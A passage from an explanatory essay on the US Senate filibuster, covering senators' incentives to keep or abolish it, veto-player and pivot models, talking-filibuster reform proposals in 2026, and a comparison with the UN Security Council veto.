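The filibuster survives in the second case, but it blocks only half as much. The two readings are therefore compatible, and majorities may tolerate the filibuster partly because it no longer stops what they want most. This probably helped Thune resist Trump's demands. His party had already passed its tax law by simple majority and could fund immigration enforcement the same way, so abolishing the filibuster would mainly have helped a voting bill that some Republicans opposed.

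An exception that suits one party better than the other would have a less predictable effect. Tax cuts fit the Byrd rule more easily than voting rights or labor law, so reconciliation may leave more of a Democratic senator's program blocked than of a Republican's. Her B would still be high, and the filibuster would do little to protect her from the next Republican tax cut.

The filibuster's scope has been shrinking since 2025. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reports that Republican leaders were discussing another reconciliation bill before the House had passed the immigration package. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, called funding agencies through reconciliation "a bad practice", though he mostly blamed Senate Democrats for making it necessary. If majorities routinely fund agencies this way, the minority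 will lose its best opportunity to bargain, because annual funding bills are among the few that Congress cannot put off indefinitely.

The Byrd rule still keeps most other policy out, but it encourages senators to disguise policy as spending. In June 2026 a House Republican proposed grants to help poorer residents obtain identity cards, which could have given her party's voting restrictions a connection to the budget. The parliamentarian largely determines whether such a connection is enough. After she advised against the ballroom money, Trump demanded that Thune fire her. Thune refused, saying of her rulings that "we lose a few, we win a few". Majority leaders have replaced parliamentarians before. If a leader appointed a parliamentarian who approved whatever his party proposed, and the presiding officer followed that advice, the party could pass most of its program through reconciliation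 without voting to end the filibuster.

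## Does blocking power cost more than it protects?

The rule B > L + R predicts a senator's vote from what she stands to gain or lose. It doesn't show whether the filibuster is good for the country, because she may vote to keep a harmful procedure that benefits her or to abolish a useful one that gets in her way.

### The case against a minority veto

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument against supermajorities in *The Federalist 22* (December 1787). He was attacking the Congress that existed before the Constitution, where each of the 13 states had one vote and the most important resolutions needed nine. An absence had the same effect as a no vote, so a few states could stop business by staying away. Hamilton complained that about a sixtieth of the country, roughly the share of Delaware and Rhode Island, had several times blocked everything.

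He thought people trusted such rules because they noticed only the bad decisions that a minority prevents, and forgot "how much good may be prevented". In an emergency, the majority would have to give the minority what it wanted to get anything done. He also argued that a high threshold makes corruption cheaper. If a majority of the 13 states could approve a peace, a foreign power that wanted the war to continue would have to bribe seven states. If approval required nine, bribing five would be enough.

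Francis Fukuyama calls a system with too many vetoes a vetocracy. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he compares how Britain and the United States make a budget. British officials draft it on ministers' instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it as a whole, usually within a week or two. An American budget spends months in congressional committees while its supporters make deals with individual members. Fukuyama argues that America's many vetoes do the most damage when the parties are far apart and about equally popular.

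Most of the obstacles he describes would survive the end of the filibuster. The port of Oakland planned in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger ships, but lawsuits and government agencies delayed the final plan until 1994. Majority rule doesn't guarantee action either. Persuasion's *Vetocracy and the Undermining of American Global Power* recounts how Kevin McCarthy needed 15 votes to become Speaker of the House in January 2023, and had to let any single member call a vote to remove him. One member did so that autumn, leaving the House without a leader and unable to act.

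Koger counts the filibuster as a fourth veto in American lawmaking. It is the easiest of the four to remove, but not necessarily the most harmful.

### Why distance matters as well as number

Tsebelis (2000) makes the critique more precise in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Tsebelis shows that fewer changes are possible when there are more veto players, or when their preferences differ more.

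Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 100, the existing law is at 45, and each player prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal. A player whose ideal is 60 will accept anything from 45 to 75, because 75 is as far from 60 as 45 is. A player at 50 will accept anything from 45 to 55. If both have a veto, they can agree only on a policy between 45 and 55. If the second player is at 47 instead, the range shrinks to between 45 and 49.

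A third veto player at 55 would make no difference, because he would accept anything the other two could agree on. But a third player at 42 would block every change, since any policy the others prefer to the existing law is worse for him.

A higher voting threshold has much the same effect, because it gives the deciding vote to someone further from the centre. Tsebelis describes the filibuster as divided government built into the Senate. Even a party that holds the presidency and both chambers usually needs some of its opponents' votes. He uses this to explain why David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), found no significant difference between unified and divided government in the number of important laws passed. Mayhew's period began in 1946, when filibusters were still uncommon, so the explanation is weaker for the early years.

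Tsebelis also gives an example of a voting threshold being lowered. Member governments of what became the European Union used to decide unanimously, so each had a veto. In 1987 the Single European Act replaced unanimity with a qualified majority on many subjects, and within five years the governments had adopted hundreds of measures and completed the single market. But they signed the act because they already wanted that market, so the lower threshold probably wasn't the only cause.

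He declines to say whether stable policy is good or bad, because people who like the existing law will want stability and people who dislike it will want change. The same caution applies to both sides of the filibuster debate, since many senators have changed their view of the rule when they moved between the majority and the minority.

### The senator at 42

In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel applies similar reasoning to Congress. He argues that the pivotal vote on a bill is often the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that gives the bill a majority. Gridlock can therefore occur even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency.

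Suppose the existing law is again at 45 and the median senator, who has as many colleagues to her left as to her right, is at 55. A majority wants to move the law to the right, but cloture requires the vote of the sixtieth senator from the right, who is at 42. She already finds the law slightly too far to the right, so she and the 40 senators to her left oppose moving it further. Their 41 votes keep the law at 45.

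The filibuster's effect depends on where the existing law lies. *Correcting Douthat on the filibuster* (Nyhan, 2010) includes a reply in which Krehbiel set out the possibilities. The table shows them for these senators, assuming the median senator chooses the proposal and the House and the president would accept it.

| Existing law | What the senator at 42 would accept | New law by simple majority | New law with 60 votes |
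|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 64 | 55 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 to 54 | 55 | 54 |
| 40 | 40 to 44 | 55 | 44 |
| 45 | No move to the right | 55 | None; the law stays at 45 |

The filibuster has no effect when the existing law is so extreme that almost everyone wants a large change. It weakens reform when the law is less extreme, and prevents it when the law is between 42 and 55.

Krehbiel was responding to the columnist Ross Douthat's claim that the filibuster tends to pull laws towards the centre instead of killing them. In his model, the filibuster never brings a law closer to the median senator than simple-majority rule would, but this result depends on the median senator choosing the proposal.

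The filibuster can also force a compromise here if the majority leader makes the proposal, as he did in the earlier minimum-wage example. If his ideal is 80 and the existing law is at 30, he can get 80 without a filibuster, because the median senator finds 80 no worse than 30. With a filibuster, he can get only 54. So Douthat's claim can be right when the leader is far from the centre and both sides dislike the existing law.

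### The case for a minority veto

*Defending the Filibuster*, by former Senate aide Richard Arenberg and former Senate parliamentarian Robert Dove, is the best-known defence of the rule. According to Brown University's *Arenberg defends filibuster* (2012), the book argues that the filibuster provides stability and deliberation and helps preserve the Constitution's checks and balances. At a Brookings Institution (2021) event, Arenberg said that extreme polarization makes the Senate's moderating role more important, whereas Fukuyama draws the opposite conclusion from the same polarization.

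Arenberg worries mainly about what a narrow majority could do alone. In Moment's *Is the Filibuster Good for Democracy?*, he observes that a Speaker who keeps her majority together can do almost anything she wants in the House, while a Senate minority can nearly always influence the result. Without the filibuster, a party with 51 senators, the House and the presidency could pass laws on its own, even if nearly half the country had voted against it.

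The same party could also lose the next election and see those laws repealed. A company deciding whether to build a factory that will run for 30 years may care less about which environmental rules apply than about whether they will change every few years. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes a widely held view that a political system's ability to keep good policies conflicts with its ability to change bad ones. The filibuster favours keeping policies, though each new majority can still change tax laws through budget reconciliation.

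Defenders also argue that needing 60 votes forces a majority to bargain. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* offers some support for this. It examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that recent laws passed with almost as much support from both parties as laws did in the 1970s. But its figures cover only bills that became law. If 60 votes are required and neither party has them, nearly every bill that passes will have support from both parties, however many others fail.

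The Center for American Progress (2019), a liberal advocacy group, argues that the gap between the 51st and 60th votes is now often too wide to bridge. In the pivot model, a wider gap makes more laws impossible to change. If the senator at 42 moved to 30, the range of laws that nobody could shift to the right would grow from 13 points to 25. Wirls, in *Why the Filibuster Must Go*, dismisses talk of deliberation and compromise as cover for senators' love of power. He may be right about their motives, but a rule can force people to compromise even if they keep it for selfish reasons.

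The case for the filibuster is stronger if minorities use it sparingly. Arenberg and Dove's 2015 article *Defending the Filibuster* quotes Robert Byrd's warning that senators who abuse the rules may provoke "draconian measures" that do as much harm as the abuse. The Independent's *US debt* claims that a single legislator can hold up a bill indefinitely in the Netherlands and Sweden but almost never does, because the losing side accepts that somebody has to govern. US senators lost much of their reason for such restraint when blocking a bill came to require almost no effort.

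### How high should the threshold be?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the protection a voting rule gives against the difficulty of reaching decisions under it. They asked what rule a person would choose for a group if she did not know which side she would be on in future decisions. She would have to consider both the harm other members could do to her by making decisions she opposes and the time and effort it takes to reach a decision. The harm falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears if every decision must be unanimous, because she can then block any decision. The time and effort rise with the required share, especially near unanimity, because each person whose vote is essential can demand something in return for it.

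The best voting threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why it should always be a simple majority, and the best threshold may be higher for decisions that can do more harm.

Let q be the share of votes needed to pass a measure. Suppose the harm from other people's decisions is 60 × (1 − q)² and the burden of reaching a decision is c × q², where c is higher when delay does more harm. These formulas are invented, but they correctly make the harm fall and the burden rise as q increases. The total is lowest when q = 60 / (60 + c), which falls as c rises.

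| Votes needed out of 100 | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of deciding, c = 40 | Total | Cost of deciding, c = 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 60 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 31.2 |
| 70 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 34.8 |

When c is 40, the best threshold is 60 votes. If delay becomes 50% more harmful, c rises to 60 and the best threshold falls to 50. A threshold that made sense when the Senate had little urgent business could therefore become too high even if nobody's opinions changed.

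This simple version leaves out Hamilton's point that people can also suffer because a decision is not made. A Black worker whom an employer refused to hire in 1946 had little to fear from a bill against discrimination and a lot to lose if it failed, so a higher threshold increased the harm to her. Government funding is similar, since an agency shuts down if Congress does nothing. Adding the harm from blocked decisions to the cost of deciding lowers the best threshold further.

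### How often does the filibuster decide the outcome?

Sarah Binder's *Stalemate* (2003) took its list of national issues from newspaper editorials and measured how many Congress failed to resolve. Curry and Lee write in *One Obstacle among Many* (2022) that her work shows the filibuster contributes to gridlock in general. They wanted to know how much of a majority party's own programme the filibuster blocks.

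They listed 284 priorities of House and Senate majorities between 1985 and 2020, taken from party leaders' opening speeches and from the bill numbers that leaders reserve for their most important measures. They then used press coverage to judge how much of each priority the party achieved, and traced where each failed measure had stopped. They blamed the filibuster if a cloture vote failed or if leaders gave up because they did not expect to find 60 votes.

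| Result for the majority party | Unified government (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Nothing | 43% | 51% |
| Share of failures due to the filibuster | About a third | Just under a fifth |

Under unified government, about 30 of the 69 priorities failed completely. The filibuster stopped about ten of these, or one in seven of all 69 priorities. The other 20 or so failed because the majority party could not agree. In 2009–10, for example, Democrats held 256 seats in the House but still needed Republican votes there to pass a climate bill, which never reached a cloture vote in the Senate. Curry and Lee also found no upward trend in the share of failures due to the filibuster, although failed cloture votes became much more common.

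These figures probably understate the filibuster's effect. Leaders may not announce goals they know cannot get 60 votes, and a bill they weaken to win those votes counts as a partial success. The study also gives every priority the same weight. But some of the ten might have failed anyway, because senators can more freely support a bill they know will not pass. Curry and Lee point out that parties complain loudly about filibusters but say little about their own divisions.

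Even if the true figure were twice as high, the majority's own disagreements would still account for many of its failures, so abolishing the filibuster would achieve less than many critics hope. But this also weakens the case for keeping it, because a party that often cannot pass its own programme is less of a threat to the minority.

### Whom does the filibuster serve?

The senators who block a bill may represent a much larger or smaller share of the population than their share of Senate seats, because every state has two senators. Hamilton objected to equal votes for states in 1787, when seven of the 13 contained less than a third of the population. By the 2020 census, the 21 smallest states held about 11 per cent of the population, and their 42 senators could defeat cloture. These senators seldom vote together, since they represent states as different as liberal Vermont and conservative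 Wyoming. A minority of senators can also represent most of the country, in which case the filibuster protects the majority of people.

Senators' representativeness can be judged by how closely their views match voters' views, as well as by the population they represent. The political scientists Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron asked voters how they would have voted on important questions in Congress, which let them place voters and legislators on the same scale. Nyhan uses their results to show that the median members of both chambers in 2005–06 were more conservative than the median voter, so the senator who could sustain a filibuster may have been closer to public opinion than the median senator was. After Democrats won the 2006 election, the median senator was almost certainly the closer of the two. The filibuster may therefore have made the Senate more representative of public opinion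 in 2005–06 and less representative in the next Congress.

Both parties have gained from the filibuster. Curry and Lee's list of blocked priorities includes Republican limits on medical malpractice claims in 2003–04 and a Democratic increase in the minimum wage in 2013–14. But southern opponents of civil rights benefited from it for much longer, and their use of it did much more harm to other people. Arenberg told Merritt, in *In Defense of the Filibuster*, that this use was an abuse, "wrong and immoral", but that the rule had been central to protecting the minority party over the Senate's whole history.

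The abuse is hard to separate from the rule, because southern senators were a regional minority resisting what a national majority wanted to impose on their states, and the filibuster protects that kind of minority. The filibuster gives power to a minority of senators rather than to minority groups. Black southerners, many of whom could not vote, had few senators willing to use it for them.

They made some of their most important gains in court instead. Fukuyama notes that the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation came from a private association's lawsuit, not an act of Congress. As Tsebelis expects, judges or officials may make changes themselves when a legislature cannot act. A court can also consider whether a minority has suffered an injustice, while any 41 senators can use the filibuster for any reason.

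On civil rights, then, the filibuster clearly did more harm than it prevented. On most other subjects, the harms and benefits are closer to even, and a high threshold is easiest to justify for decisions that would do lasting harm if they were wrong. The Senate's rules do not follow that principle. A simple majority can confirm a Supreme Court justice for life, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, even though a later Congress could repeal them.

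## Would making obstruction harder preserve the filibuster?

If senators had to give something up for each bill they blocked, they would block only the bills they disliked most, and the deciding senator would have less reason to abolish the filibuster. Mike Lee, who sponsored the SAVE America Act in the Senate, presented abolition as the alternative to making obstruction harder. In April 2026 he told Utah Republicans that if senators would not make the bill's opponents speak, "then it is time to nuke the filibuster" (Deseret News, 2026).

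Some Democrats also want to bring back the talking filibuster. Jeff Merkley of Oregon has proposed this for years, and according to *Why Democrats' purest filibuster reformer is playing the long game*, from his office, a talking filibuster "might dissipate quickly" on modest bills. In December 2026 Chris Van Hollen suggested using one for the minimum wage, so that Republicans would have to stand on the floor to block a raise instead of "phoning it in from home" (quoted in Truthout).

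### Forty-seven senators, two speeches each

Lee's plan did not need a new rule, because it relied on the existing limit of two speeches per question in a legislative day, which is in Rule XIX. The majority would have to do the following:

1. Bring the bill before the Senate. Opponents can usually filibuster this step, but a letter from Rep. Chip Roy's office (2026) explains that the House avoided the problem by sending the SAVE America Act as an amendment to a bill the Senate had already passed.
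2. Recess each night instead of adjourning, and defeat every motion to adjourn. The Daily Torch (2026) points out that a single success would give each senator two new speeches.
3. Keep 51 senators available to form a quorum. They need not sit in the chamber, according to Heritage Action's *A Guide to the Talking Filibuster*, but they must be able to get there at short notice.
4. Table every amendment, since each one entitles every opponent to two more speeches.
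5. Wait until nobody wants to speak. The presiding officer must then put the bill to a vote, which needs only a simple majority, as a congressional expert named Glassman explains in Talking Points Memo's *How Right-Wing Activists’ Seemingly Simple Trick to Pass the SAVE Act*.

The table shows how long this could take if each opponent gives two eight-hour speeches on each question and the Senate never stops sitting.

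| Opponents willing to speak | Questions | Hours | Days without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The bill | 80 | 3.3 |
| 20 | The bill | 320 | 13.3 |
| 47 | The bill | 752 | 31.3 |
| 47 | The bill and one amendment that the majority can't table | 1,504 | 62.7 |

Amendments take much less time if the majority can table them. A roll-call vote lasts at least 15 minutes, so tabling 100 amendments would add about 25 hours. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least 11 senators, and sometimes as many as 20, must support a request for a roll call, so one opponent cannot force these votes alone.

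The number of willing speakers matters most for the argument that making obstruction harder reveals what a minority cares about. Legislative Procedure's *How Republicans Can Break Democrats' SAVE America Act Filibuster* predicts that the most committed Democrats would use up their speeches first, and their leaders would then have to rely on colleagues who cared less. If only 20 of the 47 were willing to speak, the filibuster would last 13 days instead of 31.

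The same article suggests that the majority could shorten a filibuster of five-hour speeches, which would take 470 hours in total, by filing for cloture every day. Each cloture vote would interrupt a senator an hour after the Senate met, and the interrupted speech would still count. The article calculates that this would cut every senator's first speech to an hour and the total to 282 hours, or less than 12 days. But a daily vote can interrupt only one speech a day, so interrupting 47 speeches would take 47 days. If the Senate sat around the clock, the votes would interrupt at most about 17 speeches, and the filibuster would still last nearly 17 days.

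### Thune's objections and Lee's answer

John Thune, the majority leader, told Fox News in March 2026 that his staff and colleagues had "studied the history" and found no modern case of a talking filibuster leading to a bill's passage. He said that Democratic leaders had also considered the tactic and decided its drawbacks were too great. In November he was still making his other main objection, that it would give Democrats control of the floor and allow "unlimited amendments", according to Townhall's *John Thune Seems to Forget Something About the Failed Push* (2026).

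With 53 seats, Republicans could not have tabled those amendments if four of their senators had defected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Talking Filibuster Doesn’t Guarantee Unlimited Amendments* (2026) reports that Republicans doubted they had the votes to defeat amendments on expired health insurance subsidies, and feared that doing so would hurt the party in the midterm elections. The foundation argues that the majority could use the rules to limit how many amendments Democrats offered.

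Thune also worried about floor time. The Department of Homeland Security had no funding, and Fox News noted that days of speeches would delay both a funding bill and the confirmation of a new secretary. Roy answered that the Senate could switch between the bill and nominations. But the Democrats could rest whenever the Senate switched, so the filibuster would last longer and require less effort from them.

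Sen. Mike Lee thought filibustering senators would give in before they ran out of speeches. In June he proposed keeping the Senate on the bill through weekends and planned recesses, and said that "days or weeks can feel like months or years" to senators who would rather be elsewhere (Sen. Mike Lee's office, *Senator Lee on FOX News*, 2026). He also expected the pressure to produce compromises, and the filibustering senators to lose popularity as they argued against a popular bill.

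Lee was right that nobody had tried his plan. The lack of a modern success is weak evidence against it, because in the 1960s majorities largely stopped trying to outlast filibusters. The long debate that Thune held in March 2026 did not test the plan either. The blogger mattsonepoint explains in *Notes on yesterday's alleged talking filibuster* that Thune filled every available slot with his own motions and amendments, which left six questions pending and allowed each Democrat 12 speeches. The Senate then adjourned for the night, which gave each of them another 12. Lee himself did not object, according to Democracy Docket's *Here’s the latest sign that Thune isn’t going to the mat*.

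But Thune, who lacked the votes to begin, had the stronger argument. Lee's plan required a reliable majority at any hour for weeks, and it put most of the burden on that majority. Over the 31 days, each Democrat would have had to speak for 16 hours, while at least 51 Republicans would have had to stay near the floor for all 752 hours. The R Street Institute's *Save the SAVE America Act by Enforcing the Senate’s Rules* supports the talking filibuster but concedes that it is harder on the majority.

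Lost floor time seriously weakens the argument that making obstruction harder would save the filibuster. In the earlier example of 12 bills, harder obstruction reduced the number of blocked bills from 11 to two. B was then 2 and L + R was 4, so the filibuster survived. Suppose each of the two talking filibusters also uses up floor time in which the majority could have passed other bills, and the deciding senator values that time at 4. B rises to 2 + 8 = 10. L rises by 4 to 5, because she has an even chance of using the same tactic against the other party later. With R still at 3, L + R is 8, which is less than B, so she votes to abolish the filibuster.

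The majority can avoid losing that time by not calling the bill up, but then the minority has blocked it with a threat, as it does now. Truthout quotes the columnist Jamelle Bouie making a similar objection, that the mere threat of a filibuster killed many bills in the past.

### Forty-one votes to keep talking

Another design would require 41 votes to continue a debate instead of 60 to end it, so the minority would have to turn up to block a bill. On 20 March 2026 only 37 senators voted against ending debate on the Homeland Security bill, too few to continue it under this rule. More would surely have come if their votes had been necessary, but they would have had to keep coming for as long as the majority kept calling votes, including at night and on weekends. Senators would probably let a bill pass if they didn't think blocking it was worth that much of their time.

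This design fits the argument best because it burdens the minority while letting the Senate do other work between these votes. It could fail if a disciplined party got used to the routine, especially if votes came at predictable times. A majority could also exploit it by calling a vote when a few opponents were ill, since a Republican minority of 44 could spare only three members.

Sen. Jeff Merkley proposed combining a vote to continue debate with a duty to speak. In a memo quoted by his office, he gave 41 as the number of votes needed for this if all 100 senators voted, which implies that fewer would be enough if some were absent. Opponents would then have to keep somebody on the floor. If no senator was there to speak, the majority leader could schedule a cloture vote that needed only a simple majority, according to the memo as quoted by IVN.

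A single gap in debate would therefore end the filibuster, so the majority would not have to wait through 94 speeches. But a large party could fill the floor in shifts for a long time. *Oregon Sen. Jeff Merkley sees a path to reform the filibuster*, from Merkley's office, describes a later version in which each senator could speak only twice, on a bill already in its final form. This would stop opponents from using amendments to gain more speeches, though the debate could still take weeks. The Senate rejected Merkley's original proposal in 2011, when it won 46 votes but needed two-thirds.

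### A threshold that falls

The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Change the Operation of Cloture in the Senate* (2013) includes changes to the cloture threshold among its options. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, wanted the threshold to fall with each successive vote, from 60 to 57, then 54, then 51. If the majority had to file a new motion after each failure, filing the first on a Monday would lead to votes on Wednesday, Friday, and the following Tuesday and Thursday. A party with 53 seats would win on the fourth vote, and one with 56 seats would win on the third.

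Under this design, the majority has to wait to pass a bill, while the minority has to do almost nothing. The delay therefore screens out bills that the majority doesn't care about enough to wait for, however strongly the minority feels. It also gives the minority time to persuade the public. But if the Senate works on other business between votes, waiting is little burden on the majority either. The minority also loses its veto in the end, so the design would not reassure a senator who wants to keep the filibuster because she fears the next majority.

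### No filibuster on taking up a bill

A more modest reform would end filibusters on the motion to proceed but allow them on the bill itself. The minority would lose one of its two chances to block a bill. It would also lose some bargaining power, because it could no longer refuse to let debate begin until the majority promised it some amendments. The reform would save the majority time but screen out few filibusters, since 41 senators could still block any bill.

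The Senate tried to make obstruction harder in January 2013. A two-year rule let the majority leader take up a bill after four hours of debate if he guaranteed each side two amendments. According to the Congressional Research Service, a permanent change also created a quicker way to take up a bill with both leaders' signatures. Neither change made it harder to filibuster the bill itself.

Ten months later, in November, the majority used the nuclear option on nominations. This shows that cutting delay did not satisfy the majority, but it is little evidence about the effect of making obstruction harder, because the Senate had declined to try that. The dispute was also about nominees, whom the changes to the motion to proceed did not help. The SAVE America Act is a better test of those changes. In March 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to take up the bill, without a filibuster on that step, and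 it still failed because opponents could block it afterwards.

### The Civil Rights Act of 1964

Lee urged Republicans to exhaust the Democrats "the same way the Senate did" in the 1964 debate on the Civil Rights Act, according to Colorado Politics' *The ‘talking filibuster,’ explained* (2026). But that filibuster ended because the southern senators lost a cloture vote, not because they ran out of speeches. Mike Mansfield and his allies had won over many Republicans by negotiating a revised bill with their leader, Everett Dirksen.

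The long debate may still have helped. It gave the negotiators time and showed undecided senators that the majority would not drop the bill. This is close to Lee's point that pressure produces agreement. But the Democrats of 1964 had possible allies in the other party, while the Republicans of 2026 needed at least seven Democrats and had no sign that any would join them.

The case also gives some support to the argument that the filibuster survives longer when obstruction is harder. Southern senators generally saved their longest filibusters for civil rights, and after they lost in 1964 the Senate kept the two-thirds threshold for another 11 years. However, the bill's supporters had just shown that they could pass it without changing the rule, so B was low for that reason too.

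The southern senators' goal is more troubling. They were willing to talk for months because they cared intensely about keeping segregation. Making obstruction harder would have discouraged trivial filibusters but not this one, and Black Americans would still have waited for protection from discrimination. How strongly a minority feels about a bill doesn't show how badly the bill would harm that minority or whether the minority deserves to win.

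### Intensity or stamina?

Endurance is not a very good measure of how much a senator cares about a bill either. In 1950 Senator William Langer collapsed during a filibuster, according to the U.S. Senate's record of all-night sessions. When Cory Booker spoke for over 25 hours in 2025, he could not sit, eat or use the bathroom, according to NOTUS. A senator who is 80 or has a bad back might care just as much but be unable to stand and speak for that long.

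Stamina matters most when only a few senators are blocking. In the five-senator case, each would have to speak for 16 hours in little more than three days. In a filibuster by 47 senators, each would give an eight-hour speech about once a fortnight, which most could manage for a bill they only moderately disliked. A talking filibuster is therefore hard for a small group with strong feelings but fairly easy for a large party, and most blocking today comes from parties.

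Senators may not even find speaking a burden. Booker's speech delayed one confirmation vote by only a few hours, but it set a record and brought him a lot of attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans feared giving the Democrats a stage. A senator's own supporters might reward her for blocking a popular bill, and she may care more about them than about the voters who Lee assumed would punish her.

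A limit on the number of bills a party could block in each Congress would better measure how strongly it opposed a bill. Each block would leave the party with fewer for later, so it would have to choose the bills it cared about most, and its members' age and health would not matter. Party leaders would probably choose which bills to block, though, so a few senators who felt strongly about a bill might be unable to block it if their colleagues wanted to save the block for another one.

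## Why does the UN Security Council veto survive despite its costs?

The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military force, and its decisions bind all 193 member states. It has five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any decision that is not procedural, "including the concurring votes of the five permanent members". Any of the five can therefore block such a decision by voting no, though by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto.

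On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed a US draft resolution on Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975. The draft endorsed Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. Russia's own draft, which extended the mission for a year, won only three votes, and the mission's mandate expired the next day (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Russia stopped the Council from endorsing Morocco's claim, but the mission it wanted to keep ended six months earlier than it would have under the US draft. A veto cannot preserve an arrangement that needs renewing, such as a peacekeeping mandate or US government funding.

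### Why the blocked cannot change the rule

A Senate majority can end the filibuster by reinterpreting Rule XXII, but the states that a Security Council veto blocks have no similar power to end the veto. Article 108 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XVIII*) requires an amendment to win the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent ones, so any permanent member can block the veto's abolition.

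Article 109 lets two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members call a conference to review the Charter. No permanent member can veto the conference, but its proposals take effect only if all five permanent members ratify them. Reinterpreting the Charter to avoid the veto is also difficult. In 1945 the great powers claimed a veto over whether a question counts as procedural, which would stop nine members from escaping the veto by relabelling a decision as procedural.

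Abolishing the filibuster depends on the 51st most willing senator, while abolishing the Security Council veto depends on the least willing of the five permanent members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five would gain 10 from a Council without vetoes, but four would lose 4 and the fifth would lose 50. Four members would benefit overall, but the veto survives because the fifth can block the change. The other 188 states might gain far more, but their gains do not affect the outcome.

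The Charter can change when the five permanent members agree. An amendment that took effect in 1965 enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15 and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. All five ratified it, and it left their vetoes intact.

### What the vetoes have blocked

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. A draft that two members veto counts twice. Russia and China vetoed a draft on Iran in September, and Russia vetoed the Western Sahara draft in October, so the total had reached at least 323 by the end of October.

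| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 (at least) | Vetoes since 1990 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

These figures leave out "pocket vetoes", where the threat of a veto leads sponsors to drop or weaken a draft, much as a silent filibuster keeps a bill off the Senate floor. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council, says such threats helped prevent meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

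Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since the civil war began in 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people. In July 2023 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN's authority to bring aid across the border without the Syrian government's consent, so the UN then needed that government's permission to reach people in areas held by its opponents.

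Russia has used its veto to protect itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression. Other permanent members have done much the same. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN's list of vetoes, shows that Britain and France vetoed two drafts on 30 October 1956, during the Suez crisis, and that the Soviet Union vetoed one on Hungary five days later.

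Article 27 limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on coercive measures. Members have rarely obeyed this requirement since 1960. When Russia voted on its own dispute over Crimea in 2014, no Council member objected on these grounds. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have wanted to avoid questions about their own right to vote in future disputes.

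The United States has mainly used its veto to protect Israel. On 18 September 2025 it blocked a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. This was its sixth such veto since October 2023, according to TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'*.

The number of deaths these vetoes caused is harder to estimate, because a resolution does not stop a war by itself. In March 2024 the United States abstained, allowing the Council to demand a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan, but the fighting went on. A resolution would not have removed Russian troops from Ukraine either. The harm is clearest in cases like the Syrian aid crossings, where UN staff were ready to act and lacked only the Council's authority.

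### Does the legal lock explain it?

Article 108 explains why no vote has abolished the veto, but not why the other states still accept that rule. The American states got around an even stricter amendment rule. Their first constitution let any one of the 13 block an amendment, so in 1787 reformers wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it. UN members could similarly found a new organisation without a veto.

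The permanent members also have influence beyond their power to block amendments to the UN Charter. In 2012 five small countries proposed a General Assembly resolution calling for restraint in the use of the veto. The resolution would not have been binding and required no amendment. But the permanent members strongly opposed it, the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed a two-thirds majority, and the sponsors withdrew it.

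A second explanation is that a great power that lost its veto would leave the UN or ignore it. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, US senator Tom Connally told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his own copy. The threat was credible because the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had struggled without the United States.

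It is less clear that a permanent member would leave today if it lost its veto. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January 1950 in a dispute over China's seat, and the other members used its absence to support the defence of South Korea. The Soviets returned that August, but they still had their veto, so the episode doesn't show how a great power would respond to losing it for good.

A permanent member could also stay in the UN and disobey the Council. If the Council ordered Russia out of Ukraine, other states would have to enforce the order against a nuclear power, and most would probably refuse. Abolishing the veto would therefore achieve least when a permanent member is fighting the war. It might achieve more when the member is protecting an ally, because other states could sanction the ally at much less risk.

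### Acting without the Council

The third explanation is that strong states can tolerate the veto because they can act without the Council. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, uses a game-theoretic model to show that this ability can also help a superpower win agreements that other states would otherwise veto.

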